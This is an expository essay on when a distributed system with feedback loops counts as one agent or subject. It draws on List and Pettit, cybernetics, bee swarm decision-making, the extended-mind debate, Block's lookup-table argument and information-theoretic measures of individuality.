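# When a Distributed System with Feedback Loops Counts as a Single Agent

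## The question and the terms it needs

A distributed system consists of many parts that act on one another, with no single part doing the work of the whole. Brains, ant colonies, markets, companies and teams of AI programs are all examples. Philosophers, biologists, economists and computer scientists have long asked when such a system is one agent with its own goals rather than only a set of well-connected parts. A further question is whether a system that is one agent also has one point of view from which it experiences things.

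A bond market and a trading firm both contain feedback loops, yet many people would call only the firm an agent. In the market, purchases push up the price of a bond, the higher price changes what other traders buy and sell, and their trades move the price again. In the firm, traders report their positions to a risk desk, the desk adjusts their limits, and the new limits shape the positions they report the next day. People who call the firm an agent would say that it expects interest rates to rise, wants to hold less long-dated debt, and sells for that reason. When a newspaper writes that "the market wants" a rate cut, most readers take the phrase as shorthand for what many traders want.

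Economics gives some support to the ordinary view that a firm is a single agent. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, Christian List (2015) notes that economists explain a firm's conduct well by treating it as a rational maximiser of utility, and that corporations often fit this model better than most people do. So either the firm has something besides feedback that the market lacks, or counting only the firm as an agent is a prejudice in favour of formal organisations.

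### Components, coupling and integration

A component is any part of a distributed system, whether or not it is itself an agent: a neuron, a thermostat, a trader. Coupling is the causal influence of one component's state on another's. For two components with states x and y, a simple model gives each one's next state as a function of both present states:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = g(x_t, y_t)$$

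If y makes no difference to f, influence runs only from x to y, and there is coupling without feedback. If y does make a difference, x affects y, which then affects later values of x. This closed chain, through which a component's output comes back to affect it, is a feedback loop. A loop can pass through two components or many more.

Control engineers define feedback in much the same way. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the companion site to a textbook on feedback systems, describes two or more dynamical systems that influence each other, so that their behaviour is strongly coupled. Engineers call the loop "closed" while the cycle is intact and "open" once something breaks it. A household thermostat closes the loop through the air of the room. Its sensor registers the temperature, a switch turns the heater on or off, and the heater changes the temperature that the sensor registers next.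 The chain can also carry information, as in Marshall Scott Poole's definition, quoted on the web page *Feedback*. The trading firm's loop mostly carries information, since it runs through reports and limits.

Integration is the degree to which components depend on one another, so that describing them separately loses something about the whole. Two thermostats in distant houses have almost none. If they are in the same room, a description of either alone will get the temperature wrong. In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti take up a demanding version of the idea from earlier work by Albantakis and colleagues, in which every part of a unitary whole constrains, and is constrained by, other parts of it. Unlike integration, which comes in degrees, a feedback loop is either closed or not, however weak the influence that travels around it.

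### What an agent is

List uses a functional definition of an agent, which he developed with the philosopher Philip Pettit. An agent has states that represent its surroundings, states that represent its goals for them, and the capacity to act on its surroundings based on both. "Belief" and "desire" are names for whatever states play these roles, whether in nerve tissue, circuitry or the minutes of a board meeting.

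Pursuing a goal is not enough to make a system an agent. A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, thinks it implausible to call the plant an agent, because it copes with so little variation. He contrasts it with a simple robot whose only goal is to stand bottles, cups and glasses upright on a table top. When its receptors detect a bottle on its side, the robot adjusts its wheels, grip and levers to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction, and sets it upright. Bad lighting may mislead the robot about where the bottle lies, and it may knock a glass off the table. These failures don't disqualify it as an agent, because Pettit requires only that it reliably form representations and act on them in normal circumstances.

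The robot's behaviour is robust in two ways. Situational robustness is success across different circumstances, such as when the bottle is tall or squat, near or far. Internal robustness is success across different ways of realising the system's own states. Suppose an engineer replaces the robot's camera and rewires its memory, so that a different pattern of voltages now registers "bottle on its side, to the left". If that pattern still leads the robot to the bottle, the robot has the same representation in a different physical form. Pettit similarly requires that corporations be able to keep updating their attitudes when their personnel change. Without internal robustness, describing a system in terms of beliefs and goals would add little to a wiring diagram of one particular arrangement.

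A marionette shows why behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is an agent. A skilled puppeteer could make a wooden figure right fallen bottles all evening, wherever they fell, and an audience that overlooked the strings might credit it with everything Pettit's robot has. But no state of the puppet registers a bottle or sets the goal. The puppeteer sees the bottles and chooses the goal, and could just as well make the puppet knock them over. The criterion of internal robustness cannot apply to the puppet, because it has no representations that different materials could realise. Puppet and puppeteer together do pass the test, so the verdict depends on where one draws the system's edge. It is similarly unclear whether a company whose founder decides everything is an agent or only the founder's puppet.

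Even the two collaborators, List and Pettit, disagree about the lower limit of agency. List allows that a thermostat might qualify in a very basic sense, with a "belief" about the actual temperature and a "desire" about the target, though he sees little gain in describing it this way when a mechanical explanation is available. Yet a thermostat deals with hardly more variety than Pettit's sunflower. The disagreement matters little as long as no large conclusion depends on such a borderline case.

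Other definitions would count very different sets of systems as agents. For Barzegar and colleagues, an agent is a system that processes information, builds some model of its environment and uses the model in later interactions. Sorting inputs into categories is enough to count as modelling, so a system of four electrons could in principle be an agent. They place their account between one that counts every interacting system as an agent and one, which they associate with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, that requires some minimal consciousness. They also discuss a proposal that requires individuality, an asymmetry between system and environment, and norms that govern the interaction between the two, but they reject it as too demanding. The choice of definition matters for the argument because if every interacting system is an agent, integrated systems are trivially agents, and if agents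 must be conscious, they have experience by definition. List and Pettit's account leaves both steps open, which is a good reason to start from it.

### Agents made of agents

A collective agent is an agent that has other agents among its components. Your body is an agent, but on Pettit's view your cells are not, so your body is not a collective agent. He thinks ant colonies and beehives are collective agents, even though each insect contributes in a nearly mechanical way, much like a cell. Members of human groups, by contrast, knowingly go along with what the group requires of them, whether willingly or not. Someone who takes a factory job to avoid starvation still acquiesces, in Pettit's sense.

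People can act together without forming a single agent. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain into the water to save a drowning child. They share a goal and carry out a plan together, but nothing in the way the group is organised determines what it would have done with a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess at what such helpful people would think of. A corporation or a church has procedures for making new plans when circumstances change, so there is a fact, if a rough one, about what it would do. List draws the same line between joint agency, which needs only the intentions of individuals, and group agency, which needs beliefs and desires at the level of the group. The shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket at a given moment have neither kind of agency.

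### From feedback to a subject in three steps

A subject is a single point of view to which experiences belong. On the usual account, from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. List distinguishes experience in this sense from awareness, which means having information and being able to use it. An agency such as the FBI can be aware of a fact, and we need not assume that it feels anything.

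With these terms in hand, one can set out an inference that often goes unspoken when people describe a market, a hive or the internet as a mind:

1. If feedback loops connect the components of a system, the components form an integrated system.
2. If a system is integrated, it is one agent.
3. If a system is one agent, it is one subject.

Serious arguments come close to parts of these premises, though the premises are easy to doubt when stated so baldly. According to List, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, mainly because it is such an integrated system. Each premise is a general claim, so one clear counterexample would refute it.

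A feedback loop whose parts can be described separately with negligible loss would refute the premise about integration. Two electric heaters in different houses on the same street form such a loop. When one switches on, the voltage on the shared line dips slightly, so the other gives off a little less heat and runs a little longer, which in turn affects the first. An engineer who studied each house alone would miss almost nothing. A defender can reply that the two houses are integrated to a tiny degree. That saves the premise but makes it useless for the next step, since nobody thinks a tiny degree of integration makes an agent.

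The premise that integration yields a single agent has two kinds of counterexample: integrated systems that contain no agent, and integrated systems that contain more than one. The sun and its planets pull on one another, and an exact account of any one orbit has to mention the other bodies, but the solar system has no goal. In a chess game, each move depends on the one before, and no one could make sense of White's moves without Black's. The game is highly integrated, but it contains two agents who want opposite things.

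Some would go further and doubt that human groups are agents at all. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's account of group agency with an account of how individuals synchronise their intentions, based on the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello. If synchronised individuals explain everything a firm does, attributing beliefs and desires to the firm itself seems to add nothing. List answers that our best theories of firms do attribute beliefs and desires to them, and that we should accept this, at least provisionally. This is a fair reason to accept some collective agents, but it doesn't support the general premise, because economists attribute beliefs and desires only to some collectives, not to everything with tightly linked parts.

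The premise about subjects would be false if some agent had no experience or had two separate points of view. Pettit's robot looks like an example of the first, and Nagel remarked that one could ascribe intentional states to automata that experienced nothing. But nobody can observe whether a robot or a corporation has experiences, so any verdict depends on a theory of consciousness. List tentatively argues that group agents have no experiences, and he acknowledges that his argument depends on one such theory, which is still controversial.

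### Three questions that run together

What belongs to the system, whether the system is an agent, and whether it has a point of view are separate questions, and much confusion comes from using evidence about one to answer another. When a mathematician works out a sum with pencil and paper, the philosopher Andy Clark counts her use of them as part of her thinking. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse him of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is inferring that an object is part of someone's thinking from the fact that it is causally connected to the thinker. This dispute is about what belongs to the system. Whichever side is right, the mathematician was an agent before she picked up the pencil, and neither side has to suppose that her experiences extend into it.

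Deciding what belongs to a system also does not determine how many agents it contains. An ant is part of its colony, and Barzegar and colleagues count both the ant and the anthill as agents, depending on the scale of observation.

### The test cases

Eight systems test the inference at different points. Two opposed thermostats share a room. One runs a heater until the air reaches 22 degrees and the other runs a cooler until it drops to 18, so between those temperatures both machines run at once and counteract each other. A market links its traders through prices, but no trader chooses the overall result. In a flock of foraging birds, each bird may do no more than head for any food it detects and stay within a certain distance of its neighbours, yet the flock finds food in very different places. An insect colony chooses nest sites, gathers food and responds to dangers, although no insect directs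 the whole colony.

A committee has explicit procedures for reaching a common view, but majority votes on connected questions can leave it with contradictory views. An "actor–critic" learning algorithm has one component that selects actions and another that estimates how much reward will follow, and each adjusts to the other's output. In a team of language models, several running copies of a text-generating AI divide up a task and check one another's work. The copies may be identical except for what each has read so far. In a split-brain patient, surgeons have cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain, usually to control epilepsy. In the laboratory, each half can respond to things the other has not seen, but in everyday life the patient mostly behaves like anyone else.

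## What feedback between parts can and cannot do

Feedback can steady a system or push it to an extreme. In negative feedback, a change travels around the loop and returns as a push in the opposite direction. When a room cools, for example, the thermostat switches the heater on and the room warms up again. In positive feedback, the change returns as a push in the same direction and grows. If a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up a faint hum, the amplifier makes the hum louder, and the microphone picks up the louder hum, until the loudspeaker howls.

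### Purpose as the correction of error

Negative feedback looks purposeful, and a founding paper of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, treated it as central to purpose. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed towards a final condition, in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A clock serves people's purposes, but its behaviour is not purposeful in this sense because its hands move towards no final condition. The behaviour of a torpedo that homes in on a ship is purposeful, because signals from the ship keep correcting its course. If the ship turns, the torpedo's error grows, and that error causes the rudder to turn.

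The idea came out of war work. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that act to reduce the difference between the current state and a target.

Scientists had distrusted talk of purpose largely because it seemed to require a future goal to cause present behavior. In the torpedo, the present error causes the correction. Rosenblueth and colleagues also explained how purposeful movement goes wrong. If a machine chasing a moving light overshoots badly, it receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further the other way, and swings ever more widely until it misses. They saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement.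 Such a patient shows no obvious trouble at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings further and further until the water spills.

They wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but some of their own examples of purposeful behaviour lack it. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for new information about the frog to alter the strike. The snake saw the frog beforehand, so a signal from the goal arguably did direct the movement, but no feedback guides the strike once it begins. Another of their examples, a machine set to run into a lamp although it cannot detect light, lacks even that early signal.

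A different problem arises when the goal is absent. Someone who searches her kitchen for keys that she left at the office receives no signals from the keys, yet her search is still purposeful. One solution is to place the error inside the searcher, as the difference between what she sees and what she is trying to see. Yin defends a view of this kind in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, according to which organisms are collections of negative-feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. This view explains the search for the missing keys, but only by giving the searcher an internal standard for comparison, which is close to the goal state in List and Pettit's definition of an agent. It also leaves open when a collection of such systems has a goal of its own, beyond those of its members.

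### Two thermostats in one room

The opposed thermostats make this question easy to examine, because one can calculate everything they do. The following example is invented. Suppose that the room is perfectly insulated and that both machines adjust their output smoothly instead of switching on and off. At temperature T, the heater supplies heat at the rate a(22 − T) and the cooler removes it at the rate a(T − 18), where a is the strength of each machine. If C is the amount of heat needed to warm the room by one degree, then between 18 and 22 degrees

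$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = a(22-T) - a(T-18) = 2a(20-T).$$

The temperature stops changing at 20 degrees. If a is 100 watts per degree, the heater then supplies 200 watts and the cooler removes 200. If someone opens a window and the room drops to 19, the heater rises to 300 watts and the cooler falls to 100, so the room warms again. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, describes a controlled variable as one that a system keeps in a goal state against disturbances, as Romeo controls his distance from Juliet. The room's temperature seems to fit this description. The right-hand side of the equation also describes a single thermostat, twice as strong as either device, with its dial set to 20. As long as the disturbances were small, an observer with only a thermometer could not tell the two arrangements apart.

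Tampering with the machines reveals the difference. If the heater has strength h and the cooler strength c, the room settles at

$$T^{*} = \frac{22h + 18c}{h + c}.$$

Doubling the heater's strength makes the room settle at 20.67 degrees, and removing the cooler makes it settle at 22. A single thermostat set to 20 would hold the insulated room at 20 however strong its heater was, because a stronger heater would only bring the room to 20 sooner. The room with two machines settles at 20 only because their opposing effects happen to balance there.

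A badly insulated wall could even replace the cooler. If it is 18 degrees outside and the wall loses 100 watts for each degree of difference, the equation stays the same, and the room still returns to 20 degrees after every disturbance. Nobody would say that the heater and the wall have a joint goal. So a system's return to a stable resting point after a disturbance is poor evidence that its parts share a goal.

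The errors also indicate that the heater and cooler together do not have the goal of 20 degrees. According to an article in The Psychologist, negative feedback controls blood sugar because the error changes the glucose level while the glucose level changes the error, until the error "brings itself" to zero. In the room, neither error reaches zero. The heater stays two degrees short of its target and the cooler two degrees above its own, and each constantly disturbs the other. If the pair did have the goal of 20 degrees, running both machines would be an absurd way to pursue it, since a sealed room already at 20 would stay there with both off.

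A system may have a goal even if no central part sets its target. Physiologists disagree about whether the human body has such a part for temperature. The review *Fundamental Concepts of Human Thermoregulation and Adaptation to Heat* describes a "thermostat" in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, that coordinates heating and cooling around a set point. *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system* presents a rival view, in which responses such as sweating and shivering have independent loops that affect one another only through the body temperature they all influence. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* gives a similar account, in which each response has its own threshold and their combined action produces the overall "balance point".

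If the rival view is right, the body regulates its temperature somewhat as the two thermostats do. People would still be agents, because their agency does not depend on a set point in the hypothalamus. A woman who puts on a coat because she expects a cold evening has a belief and a goal, however her sweat glands work. The thermostats lack any state, central or spread across both machines, that represents 20 degrees and would lead them to compensate if one machine grew stronger. A controller that reads the temperature and turns either machine down whenever the room strays from 20 would supply that state. It would also add another feedback loop, but the target would be the important addition.

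### How a swarm breaks a deadlock

A swarm of honeybees choosing a home cannot compromise between two hollow trees in the way that a system can settle on a temperature between two others. In spring, several thousand workers leave their hive with the queen and gather in a cluster nearby, while several hundred of the oldest bees search for nest sites. A scout that has found a good site returns and performs a waggle dance, which recruits other scouts to the site. Different sites gain supporters until one group of supporters reaches a quorum.

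*Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (Seeley et al., 2012) examines how these groups affect each other. Bees have a "stop signal", a brief vibration that the sender usually delivers by butting her head against a dancer. One signal rarely ends a dance, but several make the dancer more likely to quit. The researchers filmed 40 dancers close up. Of these, 23 received a total of 109 stop signals, and those 23 quit an average of 36 seconds after the signals began.

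To find out which scouts were stopping which dancers, the team took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nest cavities and gave each a choice of two identical boxes. They marked scouts pink at one box and yellow at the other, filmed the dances, and picked up the stop signals with a microphone. While the choice was still open, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and only 24 from scouts of their own. Once a swarm had chosen, dancers received 185 signals from the other colour and 210 from their own, roughly in proportion to the number of scouts of each colour. At that stage the signals reduce dancing in general, which helps to bring all the scouts back to the cluster before it flies.

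Two more swarms had only one box to consider. While these swarms were deciding, 26 per cent of dancers received stop signals, compared with 66 per cent in the swarms with two boxes. This difference is consistent with scouts using the signal mainly against rivals.

Biologists call this mutual suppression cross-inhibition, and it also appears in models of how groups of neurons in the brain compete to determine a choice. Although each group of scouts suppresses the other, the loop as a whole is positive feedback on the difference between them, so it can produce agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 scouts dance for site A and 40 for site B. Each meeting between rivals can silence either bee, so over some period each side loses ten dancers. A has lost a sixth of its dancers and B a quarter, so 50 of the 80 bees still dancing support A. If the 20 silenced scouts follow whichever dances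 they come across, 12 or 13 will join A and the rest B, and A's lead will grow from 20 bees to about 25.

Seeley and colleagues compared three mathematical models of the process. In the first, scouts convert rivals directly to their own site. When the sites are equally good and scouts lose commitment even slightly over time, any majority loses more scouts than it gains, so the swarm returns to an even split, just as the thermostats return the room to 20 degrees. The second model, in which bees send stop signals to all dancers alike, also fails to break the tie because each side loses the same share of its dancers. The third, in which scouts mostly target their rivals, breaks the tie only if they signal above a critical rate. The even split then becomes unstable, and the swarm settles on one of the two equal sites at random. If one site is better by a large enough margin, the swarm in this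 model chooses it.

The observations show which bees the scouts target and strongly suggest that the signals end dances. The claim that cross-inhibition produces agreement depends on the models, because the researchers did not block the signals to see whether a swarm would then stay divided. The experiment also used identical boxes, so it did not test whether swarms choose the better site.

Still, unlike the thermostats' feedback, the swarm's feedback turns a conflict between parts into one course of action for the whole. An agent whose parts can disagree must be able to do this, but the ability is not enough to make something an agent. A computer's memory contains circuits in which two halves switch each other off, so each circuit settles into one of two states, yet nobody thinks that a single bit of memory has goals.

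Under some definitions of cognition, this sort of feedback is enough for a kind of knowledge. Hall (2018), in *Cognition in Dynamical Systems*, holds that a system "cognizes" when it absorbs information into its state, and that networks such as ant colonies and market economies do so as their members coordinate through positive feedback. By that standard, a swarm knows something about its nest sites, because the number of scouts supporting each site reflects what the scouts have found. List and Pettit also require an agent to have states that represent its goals, and counting scouts cannot show whether the swarm has such states or only a mechanism that usually leads it to a good home.

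### When coupling makes something part of a mind

Philosophers have argued that a person and an object can be so closely coupled that the object becomes part of the person's mind. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players must fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees mentally takes about a second. Rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, and players often do this to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant did the same job, we would call its work part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

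Clark and Chalmers's main example concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and goes to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto likewise believed it before he opened the notebook, since the entry guides what he does just as Inga's memory guides her. They also imagine a twin of Otto, physically identical to him from the skin inwards, whose notebook wrongly gives 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, and the obvious explanation is that he has a different belief.

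Clark and Chalmers count an object as part of a person's mind only if the two are coupled in a particular way. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at its contents, and he automatically accepts what he reads there. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this condition is necessary. A guidebook that someone consults once would not count, and the internet would usually fail several of these conditions.

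Adams and Aizawa reply that coupling, however strong, does not make an object part of a mind. The nerve cells that lead into a muscle make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle. If someone always carried a rock, used it constantly and trusted it completely, the rock would still not become part of her memory. They say that whether an object counts depends on the kind of process inside it. They propose that cognition requires states with "non-derived" content, meaning content that does not depend on a social convention. The words in Otto's notebook mean what they do because English speakers use them that way, whereas his brain states do not get their meaning by agreement. They add that the brain stores and processes information differently from notebooks, phones and DVD players, so there is little reason to expect one science to cover them all.

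Adams and Aizawa's conclusion is more modest than their tone suggests. In an earlier paper, *The bounds of cognition* (2001), they accept that cognition could extend beyond the brain and deny only that anyone has shown that it now does.

In *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark responds that coupling is supposed to make a notebook part of a larger system that thinks, not to make the notebook itself think. A single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think that it sees a spiral, but that is no reason to exclude it from the monkey's mind. As for conventional content, Clark imagines Martians whose brains store exact images of printed pages, which they read when they need to. We would count those images as part of Martian memory, although the words on them are just as conventional as those in Otto's notebook.

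Lassiter and Kagan (2013), in *The coupling-constitution fallacy*, argue that the charge of fallacy fails, while Aizawa (2010), in *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited*, maintains that even the crudest versions of the mistake are more common than defenders of the extended mind realise. Adams and Aizawa are clearly right that one cannot infer parthood from causal influence alone. But Clark and Chalmers don't rely on influence alone, since their conditions concern the job that the notebook does for Otto. The disagreement is over whether something that does the job of a memory is therefore a memory. Either way, a feedback loop by itself does not make two things parts of one mind, and the two heaters that affect each other through the street's power line are far from qualifying.

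Even if Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto's notebook, he was already an agent without it, as the mathematician was without her pencil. The notebook has no desires, so there is no second set of goals to reconcile with his own. Clark and Chalmers allow that another person could play the notebook's part, such as a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals. The waiter would then hold some of the customer's beliefs but keep his own wishes about his shift and tips. Clark and Chalmers also grant that experiences may depend only on what happens inside the head.

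### Whether an agent needs feedback at all

Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live*, goes further than Clark and Chalmers and argues that combinations of people and machines, and some groups, can themselves be autonomous agents. She works in a tradition in which a system must have the right internal mechanism, as well as behave like an agent, to count as one. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* gives the best-known argument for considering a system's internal mechanism, and that argument also bears on whether the mechanism has to include feedback.

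Block imagines a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Each time the person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random, and types out its next line. The machine never gives a foolish answer, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all its replies, including any clever puns.

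The machine as described contains a loop, since its earlier replies help determine which conversations it can choose from next. But the loop is easy to remove. Block also describes a version in which the programmers store only one reply to each possible remark at each point. The person's remarks alone then determine every reply, so a table could pair each sequence of remarks with an answer. A table with no loops could therefore produce any conversation that a person produces using the many loops in the brain. This means that a system does not need internal feedback to behave like an agent, at least for a limited time, and that behaviour alone cannot show that the feedback is there. A related point in arguments about consciousness is that a neural network without internal loops can reproduce the behaviour of one with them.

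If Block is wrong and the lookup table does think, then thinking does not require internal feedback. If he is right, the table could still be missing feedback, but he attributes its failure to information processing that is not rich enough. He suggests that this richness may have to do with general principles of learning and problem-solving, though he admits that he cannot say exactly what it is. Wiring a thermostat into the table would add a feedback loop without making the table more intelligent.

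Under List and Pettit's definition, the more specific problem is that the table contains the results of beliefs and goals but no states that function as beliefs or goals. If a person stopped trusting her doctor, that one change of belief would alter what she said about her pills, her appointments and her neighbour's operation. To make the machine talk as if Aunt Bertha had stopped trusting hers, the programmers would have to find and rewrite every conversation that the change affected, because no single entry in the table plays the role of that belief.

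In practice, the list would be too large to build. An hour's typing might come to 2,000 words, and even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, the list would contain 10^2000 conversations, while the observable universe has around 10^80 atoms. A system small enough to exist has to produce its answers by using the same parts repeatedly and carrying the results of one step into the next, and loops are the obvious way to do that. Any real agent that can handle open-ended conversation will therefore almost certainly contain feedback, but so will many things that are not agents.

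## Measuring integration and finding a system's boundary

Two heaters that share a power line are hardly integrated, and a chess game is highly integrated, but these are judgements by eye. Researchers use information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, to measure how much the parts of a known system depend on one another. They also use it for the harder task of finding which parts belong together.

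### Shared and joint information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit before anyone looks at it, and a coin with two heads has none. Mutual information is the amount by which uncertainty about one thing falls when someone learns another. For two variables X and Y,

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y), \qquad I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X),$$

where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X.

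Suppose two traders each buy or sell a bond every morning with even odds, and they make the same choice on nine days out of ten. An observer who has seen neither order has one bit of uncertainty about the second trader's choice. Seeing the first trader's order reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between their choices is 0.53 bits. This value would be the same if the first trader copied the second, or if both followed the same newsletter and had never met. Mutual information therefore measures dependence, which can exist without any coupling between the traders.

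Three variables can depend on one another in different ways. One is synergy, in which components carry information only jointly. For example, many houses have a staircase light with one switch at the top and another at the bottom, wired so that the light is on exactly when the switches are in different positions, a relation logicians call exclusive-or. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions of the switches, each as random as a coin toss and independent of the other, and let Y be the state of the light. Someone who sees only one switch learns nothing about the light, which is still as likely to be on as off. Each switch alone therefore gives 0 bits of information about the light, while both together give 1 bit.

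Now suppose that X₁ and X₂ are always identical, as when two newspapers print the result of the same coin toss, and that Y copies them. Each gives one bit about Y, and together they still give one bit. Information about Y that each component carries on its own is called redundancy.

A method called partial information decomposition divides everything that two components reveal about an outcome into four parts:

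$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}.$$

Red is the redundancy, Syn is the synergy, and each Un is the information that only one component carries. The first component's own information, I(X₁;Y), equals Red + Un₁, and the second's equals Red + Un₂. Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that this leaves three equations for four unknowns, so the analyst has to choose a rule for one of the terms.

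In the two examples above, the choice makes no difference as long as no term is negative. Each staircase switch alone gives zero bits, so the redundant and unique terms must be zero and the whole bit must be synergy. In most cases the choice does matter. If the light came on only when both switches were up, each switch alone would give 0.31 bits and both together 0.81. One common rule sets the redundancy at the smaller of the two individual amounts, so the redundancy is 0.31 and the synergy is 0.5. But the switches are independent, and if that means they share no information, the redundancy is zero and the synergy is 0.19. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the rival rules rest on partly incompatible requirements and that none is best for every purpose. They also note that the number of terms grows so fast that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more components.

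Researchers have used "integration" for both redundancy and synergy, which Riedl and Rosas regard as a confusion. Both count as integration in the broad sense, but redundant systems survive damage because their components carry the same information, like two copies of a newspaper. A synergistic system can lose everything if it loses a single component.

Redundancy does not imply cooperation either. When the insulated room with the opposed thermostats is between 18 and 22 degrees, the output of either the heater or the cooler reveals the room's temperature, which determines the temperature a minute later. The two machines therefore carry fully redundant information about the room's future temperature, although each uses its energy to counteract the other.

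The staircase light is a counterexample to the premise that an integrated system is one agent. Its switches carry one bit of information about the light, all of it synergy, yet the light and its switches have no goals. Systems with much more synergy can also lack goals. For example, some storage systems keep the exclusive-or of two disks' contents on a third disk, so that they can rebuild either disk if it fails. If the first two disks each hold a terabyte of independent random bits, which encrypted data closely resemble, they carry eight trillion bits of synergy about the third.

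### Systems that predict their own future

These calculations assume that someone has already chosen the system's components and boundary. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) proposes finding the boundary from measurements alone. The method is meant to work even on unfamiliar life on another planet, so it doesn't rely on membranes or reproduction. Most worker ants, for instance, never reproduce, yet the colony persists and adapts. The paper defines an individual as a collection of processes that carries information from its own past into its future.

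Let S be the present state of a candidate system, E the present state of everything else that the researchers measure, and S′ the system's state one time step later. What the present reveals about S′ splits into two terms:

$$I(S,E;S') = I(S;S') + I(E;S'\mid S).$$

The first, which Krakauer and colleagues call organismal individuality, is the information the system's current state gives about its next state. The second is the additional information the environment gives about that next state to someone who already knows the system's current state. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, treats a high second term as a sign that the researchers have chosen the wrong unit. For example, someone who has described only an animal's motor system will predict its behaviour much better after adding its metabolism, but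 adding a second animal's limbs is unlikely to help.

A third quantity, I(S;S′ | E), measures how much the system adds to what can be predicted from the environment alone. Krakauer and colleagues call this colonial individuality. They expect it to pick out microbes and other life forms that start with little information about their surroundings and regulate themselves by constantly interacting with them. This measure includes the synergy between system and environment, whereas the organismal measure includes their redundancy.

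Very simple systems can score high on either measure. Suppose someone tosses a coin into a drawer and leaves it there. Its state today perfectly predicts its state tomorrow, and the rest of the house adds nothing. The coin therefore has one bit of organismal individuality, the maximum for a two-state system. For colonial individuality, suppose a machine tosses a coin every minute and flips a switch whenever the coin lands heads. The switch's next position is the exclusive-or of its present position and the toss. Given the toss, the switch's present position provides one bit of information about its next position, again the maximum. Krakauer and colleagues' numerical example includes something close to this case. When the combination of system and environment strongly influences the next state, they find colonial individuality most visible where neither has much influence separately.

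The measures also do not determine a system's boundary, as Krakauer and colleagues admit. Enlarging the system can raise its organismal and colonial scores but never lowers them, so a search for the highest score would keep adding parts of the environment to the system. A precise boundary would require some penalty for size. The search would also be long, because there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment, according to *A coarse-graining account of individuality*. For 20 variables, that is more than a million. Baltieri (2023), in *First-principles definitions of agents*, adds that the theory leaves out action.

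Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, applied the organismal measure to simulated ecosystems and adjusted each score for group size. In their model, a species' fitness depends on the total population and on the populations of the species it interacts with, and offspring sometimes mutate into new species. They ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations at each mutation rate and calculated how well the present populations of a group of species predicted the group's future populations.

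At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher than single species, and groups of five or six scored highest. At somewhat higher rates, single species scored higher than groups, and beyond a rate of about 0.05 no stable populations formed. Nobody had programmed any interaction at the level of groups, so the result is a discovery about the model. Rajpal and colleagues describe such groups as having more "information-theoretic agency" than a single species. But List and Pettit's definition requires an agent to represent its surroundings and a goal, while the score measures only persistence. A set of species that keep one another's numbers steady will score well even if nothing in the ecosystem represents either.

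No measure of this kind can tell two exact copies of an object apart, because they have the same content. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) separates them by disturbing one. If the disturbance changes that copy's future but not the other's, there are two individuals. Doubrovinski also proves that two systems can have identical histories and still contain different individuals, so a record of what happened is not always enough to identify the individuals in a system. Similarly, only tampering distinguished the opposed thermostats from a single machine.

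In Doubrovinski's main example, too, being an individual is very different from being an agent. On a grid where each cell repeatedly takes the exclusive-or of its neighbours' values, a square q cells wide splits into four separate individuals within q steps. Every cell in the grid is the same kind of gate as the staircase light.

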